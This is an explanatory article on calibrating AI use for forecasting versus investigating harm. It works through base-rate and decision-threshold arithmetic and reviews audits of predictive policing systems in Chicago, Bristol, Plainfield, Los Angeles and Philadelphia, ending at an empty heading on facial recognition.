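# Should AI assistance be calibrated differently for preventing future harm than for investigating past harm?

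## How forecasting harm differs from investigating it

Police forces, intelligence agencies and technology companies use artificial intelligence (AI) both to forecast who may do harm and to find out who has done it. The forecasting, called threat assessment, involves judging how likely a person, group or place is to be the source of future harm. Retrospective investigation involves establishing who did something in the past and how. Both often draw on the same data. An analyst with a city's phone, travel and payment records could ask an AI system which people will attack or which people carried out a past attack, and the software might search the same tables for both. People disagree about whether the system, and those who build and use it, should treat the two requests differently.

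"Calibration" has two meanings in this debate. Calibrating assistance means setting how much evidence, caution and oversight an AI system requires before it helps or acts. For example, a chatbot might summarise a court file for anyone but require users to state the legal basis before it ranks named people by dangerousness. Statistical calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. A forecaster who gives each of 1,000 people a 30% chance of reoffending is statistically calibrated if about 300 of them do. Statistical calibration alone does little to settle what to do about the people assessed. A list that correctly gives each person a 1% chance of attacking is statistically calibrated, but about 99 in 100 of the people on it will not attack.

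One view is that AI systems should be stricter about preventing harm than about investigating it, because the person under suspicion has not yet caused the harm and may never do so. The legal scholars Matsumi and Solove argue in *The Prediction Society* (2025) that the law should treat algorithmic predictions differently from inferences about the past or present, partly because nobody can show a prediction to be false before the predicted time arrives.

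The opposite view is that AI systems should help more readily with prevention, because even a good investigation comes too late for the victim. Taipale (2007) argued in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that counterterrorism needs predictive tools.

One could also argue that the standard for AI assistance should depend only on how probable the suspicion is, how much is at stake, and how heavy the intrusion would be, whether the harm is past or future. Intrusion here means the burden that surveillance, questioning, exposure, restriction or detention places on a person. On this view, the same standard should apply to a past attack and a future one when all three factors are equal, and any difference in practice arises because they seldom are.

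### One test, two groups of people

Suppose a security agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are future attackers. The base rate, the share of the population that has the trait being tested for, is 0.01%. The agency's test catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 attackers and misses 10, who are false negatives. Among the 999,900 harmless people, it flags 9,999, who are false positives. Of the 10,089 people flagged, 90 are future attackers, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, is under 1%.

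If the same test were used to investigate a past crime committed by one of 20 people present, it would flag the culprit 90% of the time and each of the 19 innocent people 1% of the time. Over many such cases, that averages 0.9 correct flags and 0.19 false ones per case, so about 83% of its flags would be correct.

| | Mass screening | People at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000,000 | 20 |
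| Attackers or culprits among them | 100 | 1 |
| Base rate | 0.01% | 5% |
| Correct flags | 90 | 0.9 on average |
| Wrong flags | 9,999 | 0.19 on average |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 83% |

The test is no better in the right-hand column. The base rate is 500 times higher, and that does all the work.

A more sensitive test would hardly help the screening agency, which needs a test that wrongly flags fewer harmless people. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, from epicenter.works, uses nearly the same figures with a test that catches 99 of the 100 terrorists, and the chance that a flagged person is a terrorist is still about 1%. For even half the flags in the screening example to be correct, the rate of wrong flags would have to drop from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless person in 11,000. Real plots may be rarer than the example assumes. *The paradoxical math of false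 alarms*, in Scientific American, reports a rough calculation by the security expert Bruce Schneier that there would be tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat uncovered.

The investigators did well because the crime had cut the pool to 20 people, and information about the future can do that too. If a reliable informant reports that one of the 20 members of some group is preparing an attack, the figure is again 83%. An investigator who searches a very large database for a culprit after a crime loses this advantage. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that AI should be stricter about prevention in general. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper made a similar distinction between two ways of preventing terrorism. They objected to searching data for previously unknown patterns in order to predict it, but wanted agencies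 to get better at finding and combining information about specific suspects.

### How probable is probable enough

Whether 1% or 83% is enough depends on what somebody proposes to do about it. Let p be the probability that a person is a real threat. Let B be the benefit of acting if the threat is real, compared with leaving the person alone, and let C be the cost of acting against a harmless person. Acting then has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when

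pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It is 50% if B and C are equal, and 10% if B is nine times C.

Doctors and lawyers arrived at this formula separately. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version, which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer devised for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. It is the same formula with H in place of C, 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who does not have the disease. In law, as Koppl (2018) explains in *Comment on Laudan*, John Kaplan proposed in 1968 that a jury should convict only if the expected harm of acquitting is greater than the expected benefit. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as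 bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, so the 83% from the crime scene would not be enough to convict.

Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, applies the same formula to future crimes. Where a few days' confinement might prevent a murder, Jellema supposes that missing a dangerous person is ten times as bad as confining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of 9%. Where two years' confinement might prevent an assault that leaves the victim mostly unhurt, Jellema reverses the ratio, and the threshold rises to 91%. Both cases are preventive, so the difference between the thresholds comes entirely from the stakes and the intrusion, as someone who thinks it irrelevant whether a harm is past or future would expect.

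Still, B and p tend to differ between prevention and investigation. B tends to be higher for prevention because the harm can still be averted. An investigation cannot avert an attack that has already happened, but it can bring justice to the victims, deter others, clear innocent suspects and catch a culprit who might strike again. These benefits are worth a good deal, but usually less than the lives that prevention could save. Prevention also tends to have a lower p, because no event has yet narrowed the pool of possible attackers, and a person who now intends to attack may give up or fail without anyone intervening.

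The rise in B depends on how much the intervention reduces the risk. In the medical model, a treatment that does nothing has no benefit, however ill the patient is. Similarly, an interview that dissuades one attacker in ten has a tenth of the value of stopping an attack. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that ranking people by risk is different from ranking them by how much an intervention would change what happens to them. The riskiest person on a list may be the one a police visit affects least.

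Some invented values show how the higher B and the lower p have opposite effects. Suppose a needless interview does 1 unit of harm and interviewing a real attacker does 1,000 units of good. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the screening agency's flags are well above it because they are correct 0.9% of the time. By this calculation, the agency should interview all 10,089 people. Now suppose the agency wants to detain them instead, and that needless detention does 1,000 units of harm and detaining a real attacker does 1,000 units of good. The threshold rises to 50%, and every flag is far below it. The formula therefore supports neither general strictness about prevention nor general readiness to help with it, since the same list can justify interviews but not detention.

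American law on police stops works similarly. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a case in which police had stopped a driver 12 days after a tavern robbery because a flyer named him as a suspect. The court's earlier cases on brief stops without probable cause (the stronger evidence that an arrest requires) had involved crimes that were under way or about to happen, and an appeals court had concluded that police could not use such stops for finished crimes. Under that rule, police would have had more freedom to intrude on people to prevent crimes than to investigate them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It applied the test it already used for imminent crimes, weighing the intrusion on the person against the public interest in making it. It also accepted that the weights may differ, because a stop after the fact does less to prevent crime, is usually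 less urgent, and gives officers more choice of when and where to act. The ruling covers serious completed crimes and leaves open whether police may make such stops for every past offence.

### What the formula leaves out

People disagree widely about the values of B and C. Jellema cites a survey about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals in which the median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain when it was required. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. In Kaplan's formula, those answers give thresholds of about 99% and 12.5% for the same action. In another study, judges asked how probable danger must be before a short involuntary commitment gave figures between 1% and 56%. Jellema tried setting a threshold for a fictional sanction of up to two years in a treatment facility, and the first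 set of values gave about 10%. Jellema thought that was far too low, gave more weight to the harm of detaining a harmless person, and got 52%. Jellema openly defends this way of reasoning, and it is a respectable one, but it means that the formula refines a judgement people must first form some other way.

The formula also adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. In the interview example, 9,999 harmless people bear the burden so that others may be safer, and if the data lead the agency to the same neighbourhoods every year, the same people bear it repeatedly. In an essay for TeachPrivacy, Solove quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as saying that predictive AI disproportionately harms groups that society has already excluded and disadvantaged.

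Rights are also hard to include in the calculation. When a court punishes a guilty person, it can at least in theory discount the suffering because the person deserves it, but someone detained on a correct forecast has not yet done anything to deserve it. The legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson, whose argument Jellema reports, conclude that even correct preventive detention does moral harm, because it puts the detained person's welfare below the public good. Jellema subtracts this harm from B, but one can also deny that a right belongs in a sum at all. That is one of several objections to pure probability reasoning that emerge from thought experiments about restricting people.

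Incentives are missing as well. The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed lowering the standard of proof for repeat offenders from "beyond a reasonable doubt" to about 70%, arguing that wrongly acquitting them leads to more crime later. Laudan would thus include a preventive benefit in the B of an investigation. Koppl replies that if the criminal record alone makes a jury think a repeat offender is more than 70% likely to be guilty, the jury could convict even when the other evidence points towards innocence. Police would also have more reason to look among past offenders for someone to blame for unsolved crimes.

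Finally, the formula compares only acting and doing nothing, but a milder step is nearly always available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor. Below the lower one the doctor leaves the patient alone, above the upper one the doctor treats, and in between the doctor runs another test first. An agency can likewise check 10,089 names against records it already lawfully holds, which burdens each person far less than an interview and may leave a list short enough for interviews to make sense. But the extra check has to bring new information, because running a similar algorithm over the same data will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

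### Why forecasts are harder to check

All of this assumes that somebody knows p. For a forecast about a person, p is hard to measure, and acting on the forecast makes it harder. Suppose police detain 50 flagged people and no attack follows. They may have stopped 50 attacks or locked up 50 harmless people, and the absence of an attack doesn't show which. Matsumi and Solove call this the preemptive intervention problem. They add that a prediction can also shape the future it describes, in which case its coming true is weak evidence that it was right to begin with.

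*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses bail records from New York City, where a detained defendant cannot commit misconduct before trial and so counts as having committed none. To find out how often judges err, a researcher needs the rate of misconduct that would have followed if judges had released everyone. The records don't contain that rate, so the paper infers a range for it. Raji and colleagues describe another problem. If an institution has learned to help people, for example by offering better support before trial, its old data will overstate the risk that people pose today.

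Some forecasting failures come to light on their own. Hospitals in the United States widely adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose reported accuracy was strong. Raji and colleagues recount that when outside researchers compared its predictions with what happened to patients, it had missed 67% of those with sepsis. The researchers could detect these misses because the patients visibly developed sepsis. Attackers whom a forecast misses also come to light when they attack, but no such event reveals that a person an agency detained was harmless.

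A past crime leaves evidence that exists apart from anybody's suspicion, such as DNA, camera footage or a receipt that supports an alibi. The accused can challenge it, and investigators can test it again years later. Such evidence does not make verdicts reliable. Koppl describes a British study in which a second, "shadow" jury heard the same cases as the real one. The juries disagreed in 7 of 28 comparable cases, and one of them must have been wrong each time, so the average error rate was at least 12.5%. But each of those cases concerned whether something had happened, which new evidence might still reveal, whereas no later discovery can settle what a person detained to prevent a crime would have done if left free.

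The difference narrows when a plan has left traces. Police who find explosives and a map of the target are partly investigating the preparation, which has already happened, and they can test that evidence as they would any other. For common outcomes, such as missed court dates, Raji and colleagues recommend measuring whether a tool changes decisions and results, for instance by showing judges the risk score in some cases and withholding it in others. Attacks are too rare for such a trial to reveal much, and few agencies would leave a suspected attacker alone to run one. An auditor can still learn something without data on outcomes. *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) presents a method that uses only people's background data and the system's predictions to estimate how far its forecasts reproduce a person's past. A poor result would be a reason to distrust the stated p, but a good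 result would not show that p is right, so an agency that gets one still has grounds to prefer actions it can reverse.

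## Police systems that predict crime: Chicago, Avon and Somerset, and Plainfield

A forecast about one person is hard to check, but a police force that scores thousands of people or places for years leaves records that others can audit. Auditors, journalists and researchers have examined systems that score people in Chicago and in the area around Bristol, in the west of England, and systems that mark places on a map in Plainfield, New Jersey, and in Los Angeles. They mainly asked how often the forecasts were right and whether acting on them did any good.

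### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began scoring people with models from the Illinois Institute of Technology, at a cost of $3.8 million in federal grants. The models estimated how likely a person was to become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, as the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General (2020) explains in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*. The department called the first five versions the Strategic Subject List.

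Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, describe the first version of Chicago's model. Earlier research had linked a person's risk of dying by homicide to their associates, so the model searched arrest records for ties to people who had later been killed. A man had a first-degree link if police had once arrested him together with someone who later became a homicide victim. He had a second-degree link if police had arrested him with a friend, and had arrested that friend on another occasion with the future victim. The model added up the links from the past five years, giving recent ones more weight, and each further link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. It used no other information, so a person's own violence had no effect on the score.

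Police staff then edited the results by hand, aiming to give each district its 20 highest-scoring people plus anyone with the maximum score. In March 2013 they sent district commanders a list of 426 names.

By the fifth version, the model had dropped the links and relied on each person's own record. It counted the times they had been shot or assaulted and their arrests for violence, drugs and illegal weapons. It also used their age at their latest arrest, any gang affiliation, and whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling. The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the offence, and by July 2018 it had scores for 399,412 people. The system was meant partly to find future victims, but it left out some of the people in most obvious danger. Gunshot victims whom police had never arrested got no score, because the department had no identification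 numbers for them.

After a legal dispute with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the department released the scores without names. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) found that age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in the scores. They ran up to 500, and the department said it paid closer attention to people at 250 or above. Of the 398,684 people in the data, 287,404 (72%) scored more than 250. That is about 24 people for every officer in the department.

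Police used the scores in ways that had very different consequences for the people scored. In the mildest, called Custom Notifications, officers visited people at home with community members and social workers, warned them of the danger they were in and offered services. But a commander could also use a score as one of ten criteria for a programme in which police and prosecutors sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers began mentioning scores in arrest reports. Under the department's own orders, even a home visit could lead to harsher charges after a later arrest, whether or not the person had ever been convicted of anything. Police therefore used the same score for both offers of help and tougher prosecution, even though the two have very different thresholds for action.

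### What the list achieved

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, followed the 426 people for a year to see whether being on the list changed what happened to them. The police refused to choose the listed people at random from everyone at high risk, which would have been the cleanest test. But the hand-editing had left many people with similar scores off the list, so the researchers used them for comparison. They started with 17,754 people who had arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest history, earlier contact with police and risk score. After weighting, the comparison group was statistically equivalent to about 273 people. The listed people still had somewhat higher scores, so the researchers adjusted for that difference.

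People on the list were shot or killed at about the same rate as the comparison group. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced. But the researchers found similar drops when they reran the analysis with false start dates in the preceding months, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

Police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting as people in the matched group. This was the only significant difference among five outcomes, and it rests on 9 arrests among the listed people and 5 in the matched group, so its exact size is unreliable. The department's explanation to the researchers was that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues thought this was more likely than the list having somehow provoked more shootings, but they couldn't rule that out because dates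 were missing.

Police were thus using a tool for preventing violence to investigate it, though nobody had tested it for that purpose. The first version estimated people's risk of being killed, rather than their risk of killing someone. A detective who starts with such a list will find more of the culprits who are on it but may stop looking too soon, which is similar to Koppl's worry about repeat offenders. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. The arrest figures alone can't show whether it did, because an arrest may not lead to a conviction.

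The finding that the list prevented nothing also needs a caveat, because police did hardly any prevention work that could be evaluated. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their districts, and more than two-thirds never mentioned the list. Commanders had no specific instructions, and most just told officers to contact the people on it. Officers were about 50% more likely to fill in a contact card about someone on the list than about someone in the comparison group. The study therefore shows that a list plus more police contact did not reduce shootings, though a serious programme of support might have done better.

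It also shows how hard homicides were to forecast, since only 3 of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. The listed people died by homicide at 233 times the rate of Chicagoans without criminal records, but more than 99% of them survived the year.

The Chicago Police Department replied in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It correctly pointed out that RAND had evaluated how the list was used, not how accurate the model was, and had studied only the model's first version. It also said that the fifth version was more than three times as accurate and that no version had used race, gender, ethnicity or neighbourhood. The Illinois researchers reported that 29% of the 400 people a later version ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but Chicago's inspector general found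 that neither the department nor RAND had ever evaluated versions two to five.

The inspector general also found problems with how the department ran the system that would have undermined even an excellent model. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person could stay out of trouble for two years without changing their score. Two commanders knew of no formal training. One district commander thought about 95% of scored people were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed only 16.3% as members. All sworn officers could look up anyone's score, and nobody monitored how they used it. The model also counted arrests that ended in acquittal or no charge as if the person had committed the offence.

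The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a later presentation to a National Academies workshop, Hollywood concluded that the forecasts were statistically valid but too weak and general to guide action. The models mostly predicted victims, and people are at risk of being shot for very different reasons, so a score gave officers little idea of what to do. Hollywood also thought the public had feared the system more than its use warranted, partly because people took it for a list of bad guys, a mistake some police had also made.

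### Half a million people in Bristol

Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, tried to predict much more than shootings. Wilding and Burgess reported on the programme for Liberty Investigates and WIRED in June 2026, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, using hundreds of pages of official records. Liberty Investigates belongs to the campaign group Liberty, which supports a Bristol resident's legal action over the programme. However, the most damaging evidence comes from the authorities' own files and a review the council commissioned.

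The police and Bristol City Council launched the Think Family Database in 2016. It holds records on close to half a million people, including police intelligence, housing status, mental health records, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. They wanted to notice families in trouble earlier. A school might know a child was missing more lessons, and the police might know the child had just witnessed domestic abuse, but neither fact alone would bring in a social worker. The authorities did not ask residents for consent. They relied on laws that let public bodies share data to meet duties such as protecting children, and only later offered an opt-out in council tax letters.

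The police built at least 23 predictive models, some on this database and others for their own work. The models covered burglary, domestic abuse, missing people and failure to appear in court, among other things. A separate Offender Management App was designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. The force was using overlapping data to try to identify both children who needed protection and adults it should monitor.

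One model estimated a child's risk of sexual exploitation. The children's charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, which the model used to search for similar children. Persistent absence from school, mental health concerns and social ties to vulnerable people or likely abusers raised a child's score. Gary Davies, who led the joint team, recalled that most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers, so the output mostly repeated what staff knew.

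The model then got worse because the police rebuilt the scores from police data alone. They had wanted to score children across five council areas but could not agree data-sharing terms with the other councils. Council staff found that children they knew to be vulnerable no longer appeared in the results. One complained that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than people who had committed burglaries. A model built only on police records will tend to identify children the police already deal with and miss an exploited child who has told nobody. False negatives were the main danger here, since a missed child might go without protection.

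By June 2023 the council had stopped using this model and a similar one for criminal exploitation, which staff had described as "not fit for operational use". The non-profit Social Finance reviewed the project that year and found the shared database useful to child protection staff, but called the risk scores its weakest element. It could not test the scores properly because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Public records requests also found no record of the decision to abandon the models, so a family whose child had received a wrong score would have little chance of learning what went wrong. Davies says the harm would have been minimal because staff never relied on the scores. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, thinks the scores seriously affected some young people.

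The police force released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of its models, covering 2017 to 2024. The journalists gave them to Eticas, a company that audits AI systems. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision (also called positive predictive value). For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by one burglary model went on to offend. Some models' results also fluctuated in a way that Eticas considered untypical of well-run systems. The police replied that they had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated process had kept auditing it on an old data file. If so, its errors harmed nobody, but the explanation suggests that no one was reading the audits.

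The model in the Offender Management App did much better. According to audit data from July 2025, about three in four of the people it flagged offended, although it flagged only one in three of those who offended. Its precision is probably high partly because the base rate is high. The police told John Pegram, the resident bringing the legal action, that he had a profile but no score because they had not linked him to any offence in the past two years. If the app scores only people with a recent link to an offence, many of them will offend again however well the model predicts. The force can also count only the offences it learns about, and it may learn about more offences by people it watches closely.

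When asked about safeguards, the force said that a police expert reviews each model before deployment, that it updates or switches off models with problems, and that it is now looking for an independent party to review them. Its website describes an ethics group for data science projects, but the group has never met. The force said this was because no model had raised potential ethical issues. The council said that it now uses prediction only to identify young people at risk of being out of education, employment or training after they leave school, and that analytics had never replaced professional judgement.

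### Predicting places

Most predictive policing systems predict where crime will happen. The best-known is PredPol, which its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021. It uses reports of past crimes to predict where a given type of crime is likely during the next shift, without naming anyone, and marks those places as small boxes on a map. Patrols visit the boxes when they have time.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* tested 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people. The software had issued 23,760 predictions between February and December. A patrol might deter the predicted crime and make a good forecast look wrong, so the journalists excluded 129 predictions for areas that police cars had entered. They compared the remaining 23,631 with crime reports, counting a hit if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that area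 during the predicted shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions were hits, a rate below 0.5%, and for burglary the rate was 0.1%.

Those figures are less conclusive than they look. Victims in the United States report fewer than half of all crimes to the police, so some predictions counted as misses may have been correct. More importantly, a hit rate means little without a baseline. Suppose a town has 1,000 boxes and one robbery every five shifts. The chance of a robbery in a randomly chosen box during a given shift is then 0.02%. Software with a hit rate of 0.4% would be 20 times better than chance, yet officers following it would still find nothing on 249 of every 250 visits. The Markup did not compare Geolitica with chance or with an experienced officer, so its test shows that the forecasts were of little practical use in Plainfield, but not that they were no better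 than chance. The software averaged about 80 predictions a day there, in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in a day. Police officials said they had not used it to direct patrols and had eventually dropped it.

A randomised trial in three areas of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, in England, compared the software with police analysts and produced the best results for this kind of software. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) summarises it. Crime was almost twice as likely in the places the algorithm chose as in those police analysts chose. Patrols that followed the algorithm cut expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from following the analysts. The software's developers co-wrote the study, which is a reason to want a replication.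 Saunders and colleagues cite another field experiment, in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which patrols based on predictions did not reduce property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing. Kent Police later cancelled its PredPol contract and said it had been "challenging" to show the programme reduced crime.

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) ran a larger independent test with a rival program, HunchLab. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In the first group, officers heard about the predicted boxes at the start of their shift. In the second, a marked police car spent the shift patrolling the boxes, and in the third an unmarked car did. The fourth group carried on as usual without seeing the predictions. With marked cars, property crime in and around the boxes was 31% lower than expected, while the other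 two approaches had no noticeable effect. But there were so few crimes in such small areas that the 31% result was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. None of the approaches showed a benefit for violent crime.

In the districts that carried on as usual, the predicted boxes and the blocks around them made up about 7% of the area and contained about 14% of the property crime. That is about twice what a random choice of areas would contain, even though the researchers had restricted the software in ways that reduced its accuracy. Forecasts of places can therefore beat chance, but whether they reduce crime seems to depend on what police do there. A visible police car is the most promising response so far.

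Everyday use is harder to assess. Los Angeles had used PredPol since 2011, and by the time of the 2019 audit was using it for car theft and theft from cars. When the Los Angeles inspector general tried to work out whether it had helped, two systems for recording patrol time gave very different totals. For the Devonshire area, one showed 3,877 hours in PredPol's boxes over a year and the other showed 901. In January 2019, about 74% of recorded visits lasted less than a minute, so many officers were probably driving through. The most visited box, with 458 visits that month, had a police facility inside it. The inspector general rightly declined to draw a conclusion about crime from these data.

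Those short visits also show why flagging a place usually burdens people less than flagging a person. A car passing through a street for 30 seconds has very little effect on each resident, and the box may be somewhere else tomorrow. A personal score can stay with someone and appear in an arrest report or reach a prosecutor's office. Place forecasts are also easier to test than predictions about individuals, because researchers can randomise patrols between districts without holding anybody in custody.

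Still, a mistaken box can do harm. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by the company's founders, told The Markup that sending police where crime does not occur is destructive, because bad things can happen when they arrive. An officer who expects a burglary may suspect whoever is walking past, although the box is not evidence against any particular person. These harms may also fall repeatedly on the same people. An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo covered 38 American cities and found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But a place can also get help that does not involve police. When an analysis in Newark, New Jersey, linked many assaults to vacant lots, a housing organisation used the data to decide which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

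### How a forecast can feed itself

Police may repeatedly target one neighbourhood because of a feedback loop, in which police records shape the forecast and the forecast shapes later records. Suppose two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, each have 100 drug offences a month. Nobody reports them, so police learn of them only by patrolling, and each patrol records 10. Because police patrolled Northside more heavily in the past, their records begin with 60 offences there and 40 in Southside. A program now sends eight of the city's ten patrols to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded offences, and two to the other.

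| | Patrols, Northside / Southside | New offences recorded | Total on record | Northside's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60 / 40 | 60% |
| Month 1 | 8 / 2 | 80 / 20 | 140 / 60 | 70% |
| Month 2 | 8 / 2 | 80 / 20 | 220 / 80 | 73% |
| Month 3 | 8 / 2 | 80 / 20 | 300 / 100 | 75% |

In the first month, the eight patrols in Northside record 80 offences and the two in Southside record 20. Because these records support the forecast, the program sends the patrols out the same way again. Northside's share of the records keeps climbing towards 80%, although the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. The forecast will look more accurate every month to an auditor who checks it against police records.

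A less extreme rule would send patrols in proportion to past records. Northside would then get six patrols and Southside four. The patrols would record 60 offences in Northside and 40 in Southside, so Northside's share would stay at 60%. The original error would not grow, but the new records would never correct it.

The loop is much weaker when victims supply the data. If half the car owners in each neighbourhood report thefts, the records will show equal numbers wherever the patrols go. This is a reason to use PredPol for car crime, as Los Angeles did, and a reason not to use any such program for drug offences. Patrols can also deter crime, which lowers the count, and therefore the forecast, where they go. But victims' reports have their own biases. The Markup cites a 2012 federal report which found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than White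 and better-off ones.

There is little direct evidence of the loop from these cities. A second study of the Los Angeles trial found no statistically significant difference in the share of minority people among those arrested when police used the algorithm. That is reassuring about the short term, but the loop would build up over years of retraining, and it could concentrate an area's arrests on fewer streets without changing the racial mix of the people arrested.

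Scoring people can create the same kind of feedback loop. Until 2018 Los Angeles also ran a Chronic Offender Program, in which analysts gave people points for things such as gang membership and violent crime. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added another point. Police staff told the inspector general that this meant a recorded interview connected with a gun, but the documents did not define it. Each area was supposed to keep at least 12 people on its list, even if it had few or no chronic offenders. Officers could use the list to look for people proactively, so being on it could lead to a contact that helped keep the person there.

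Chicago's later models used arrests, so the same thing could have happened there. RAND's data only partly support this. Officers had more contact with listed people, but the increase in arrests overall was too small to distinguish from chance.

### The case for prediction

Defenders argue that police have to make forecasts anyway. A department with ten free patrol cars must send them somewhere, and without a model it will rely on habit, hunches or the loudest complaint. The results from Los Angeles and Philadelphia support this argument for forecasts about places, but the audits give it much less support for forecasts about people. A system in which 72% of the people scored are above the threshold for closer attention does very little to help police set priorities. The money for software could also be spent on other things. A Plainfield police captain thought the city might have done better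 to spend its $20,500 first-year subscription on a summer mentoring programme.

The legal scholar Michael Tonry, whose argument Saunders and colleagues discuss, adds that prediction is less troubling in policing than at sentencing, because a judge will review the case before anyone is punished. That safeguard applies to punishment, but no judge reviews a decision to stop someone more often or visit them at home, and most of the Chicago list's effects were of that kind.

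Another defence of prediction is that it can be used to help people. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people it ranked highest, 13% (about 65) suffered a gunshot injury within 18 months. If a city offered all 500 a place on a good support programme, it would reach those 65, and the other 435 or so would lose little by getting an offer they didn't need. For an offer that mild, 13% is well above the action threshold. The model also predicts shootings rather than arrests, so its target depends far less on whom police choose to watch.

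This is the strongest argument for scoring individuals, and the Chicago audits don't refute it. They do show that a city would have to prevent scores meant for support from being used for enforcement. Chicago police described home visits as an offer of support, but their own orders tied the visits to harsher charges, and officers searched the list for suspects. Davies recalled that people in Bristol accepted the use of their data to support them but did not want the authorities to use it against them. A city could respect that wish by keeping the scores with a health or social service and barring police and prosecutors from seeing them, but it would also need a programme that works.

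Finally, defenders rightly point out that human judgement is also biased. The commander who assumed nearly everyone on the Chicago list was a gang member is a good example. Chicago's inspector general sensibly recommended that the department, after dropping the model, check whether officers' other ways of identifying people at risk had any empirical basis. But none of these systems removed human judgement. Chicago staff edited the list, commanders decided what to do with it, and Los Angeles analysts chose whose history to examine. The better argument for a model is that outsiders can test it in a way they cannot test a hunch. They can do so only if its owners keep the code, the variables and the results, and the owners in Bristol had lost the code and the variables.

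### Current policy in the United Kingdom

The British government wants police to use much more AI. In June 2026 it launched PoliceAI, a £75 million body that will help introduce AI tools in the 43 police forces of England and Wales. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes the plan as a way to speed up investigations and automate paperwork, potentially freeing 3,000 officers for other duties. PoliceAI is part of the College of Policing, which sets standards for the police. The college's chief executive, Andy Marsh, ran Avon and Somerset Police while it was expanding its predictive models. He told an interviewer that the college was examining about 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing, and would test them rigorously and spread the ones that work "like wildfire".

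Rules are developing more slowly. The EU's ban on some forms of crime prediction does not apply to British forces. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced on 4 November 2026 that the government would create an independent watchdog to oversee how police use "current and future technologies". The new safeguards focus on facial recognition, but the watchdog's remit is broad enough to include prediction. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* asks for more, including binding rules on the data police may use, compulsory independent testing before deployment, and a right for people to know about and challenge decisions influenced by AI. Several of these demands correspond to failures in Bristol, where residents did not know they had scores and reviewers could not find the code.

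Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry on 25 November (*New inquiry*, 2026) that will examine whether new police technologies deliver the benefits forces expect. It will also consider the government's proposal to buy technology centrally through a new National Police Service so that forces can adopt it faster. Central buying could end the use of undocumented local models like Bristol's, but it would also send a bad model to every force at once.

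## Finding a suspect after a crime: facial recognition and location searches

Police also use AI to find suspects for crimes that have already happened. American police have jailed people for months over crimes in states they had never visited, because software matched their faces to a picture connected with the case. This happened even though detectives can check a suspect against the time and place of a known crime, which should make searching for a culprit safer than searching for future offenders.

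### How a facial recognition search works

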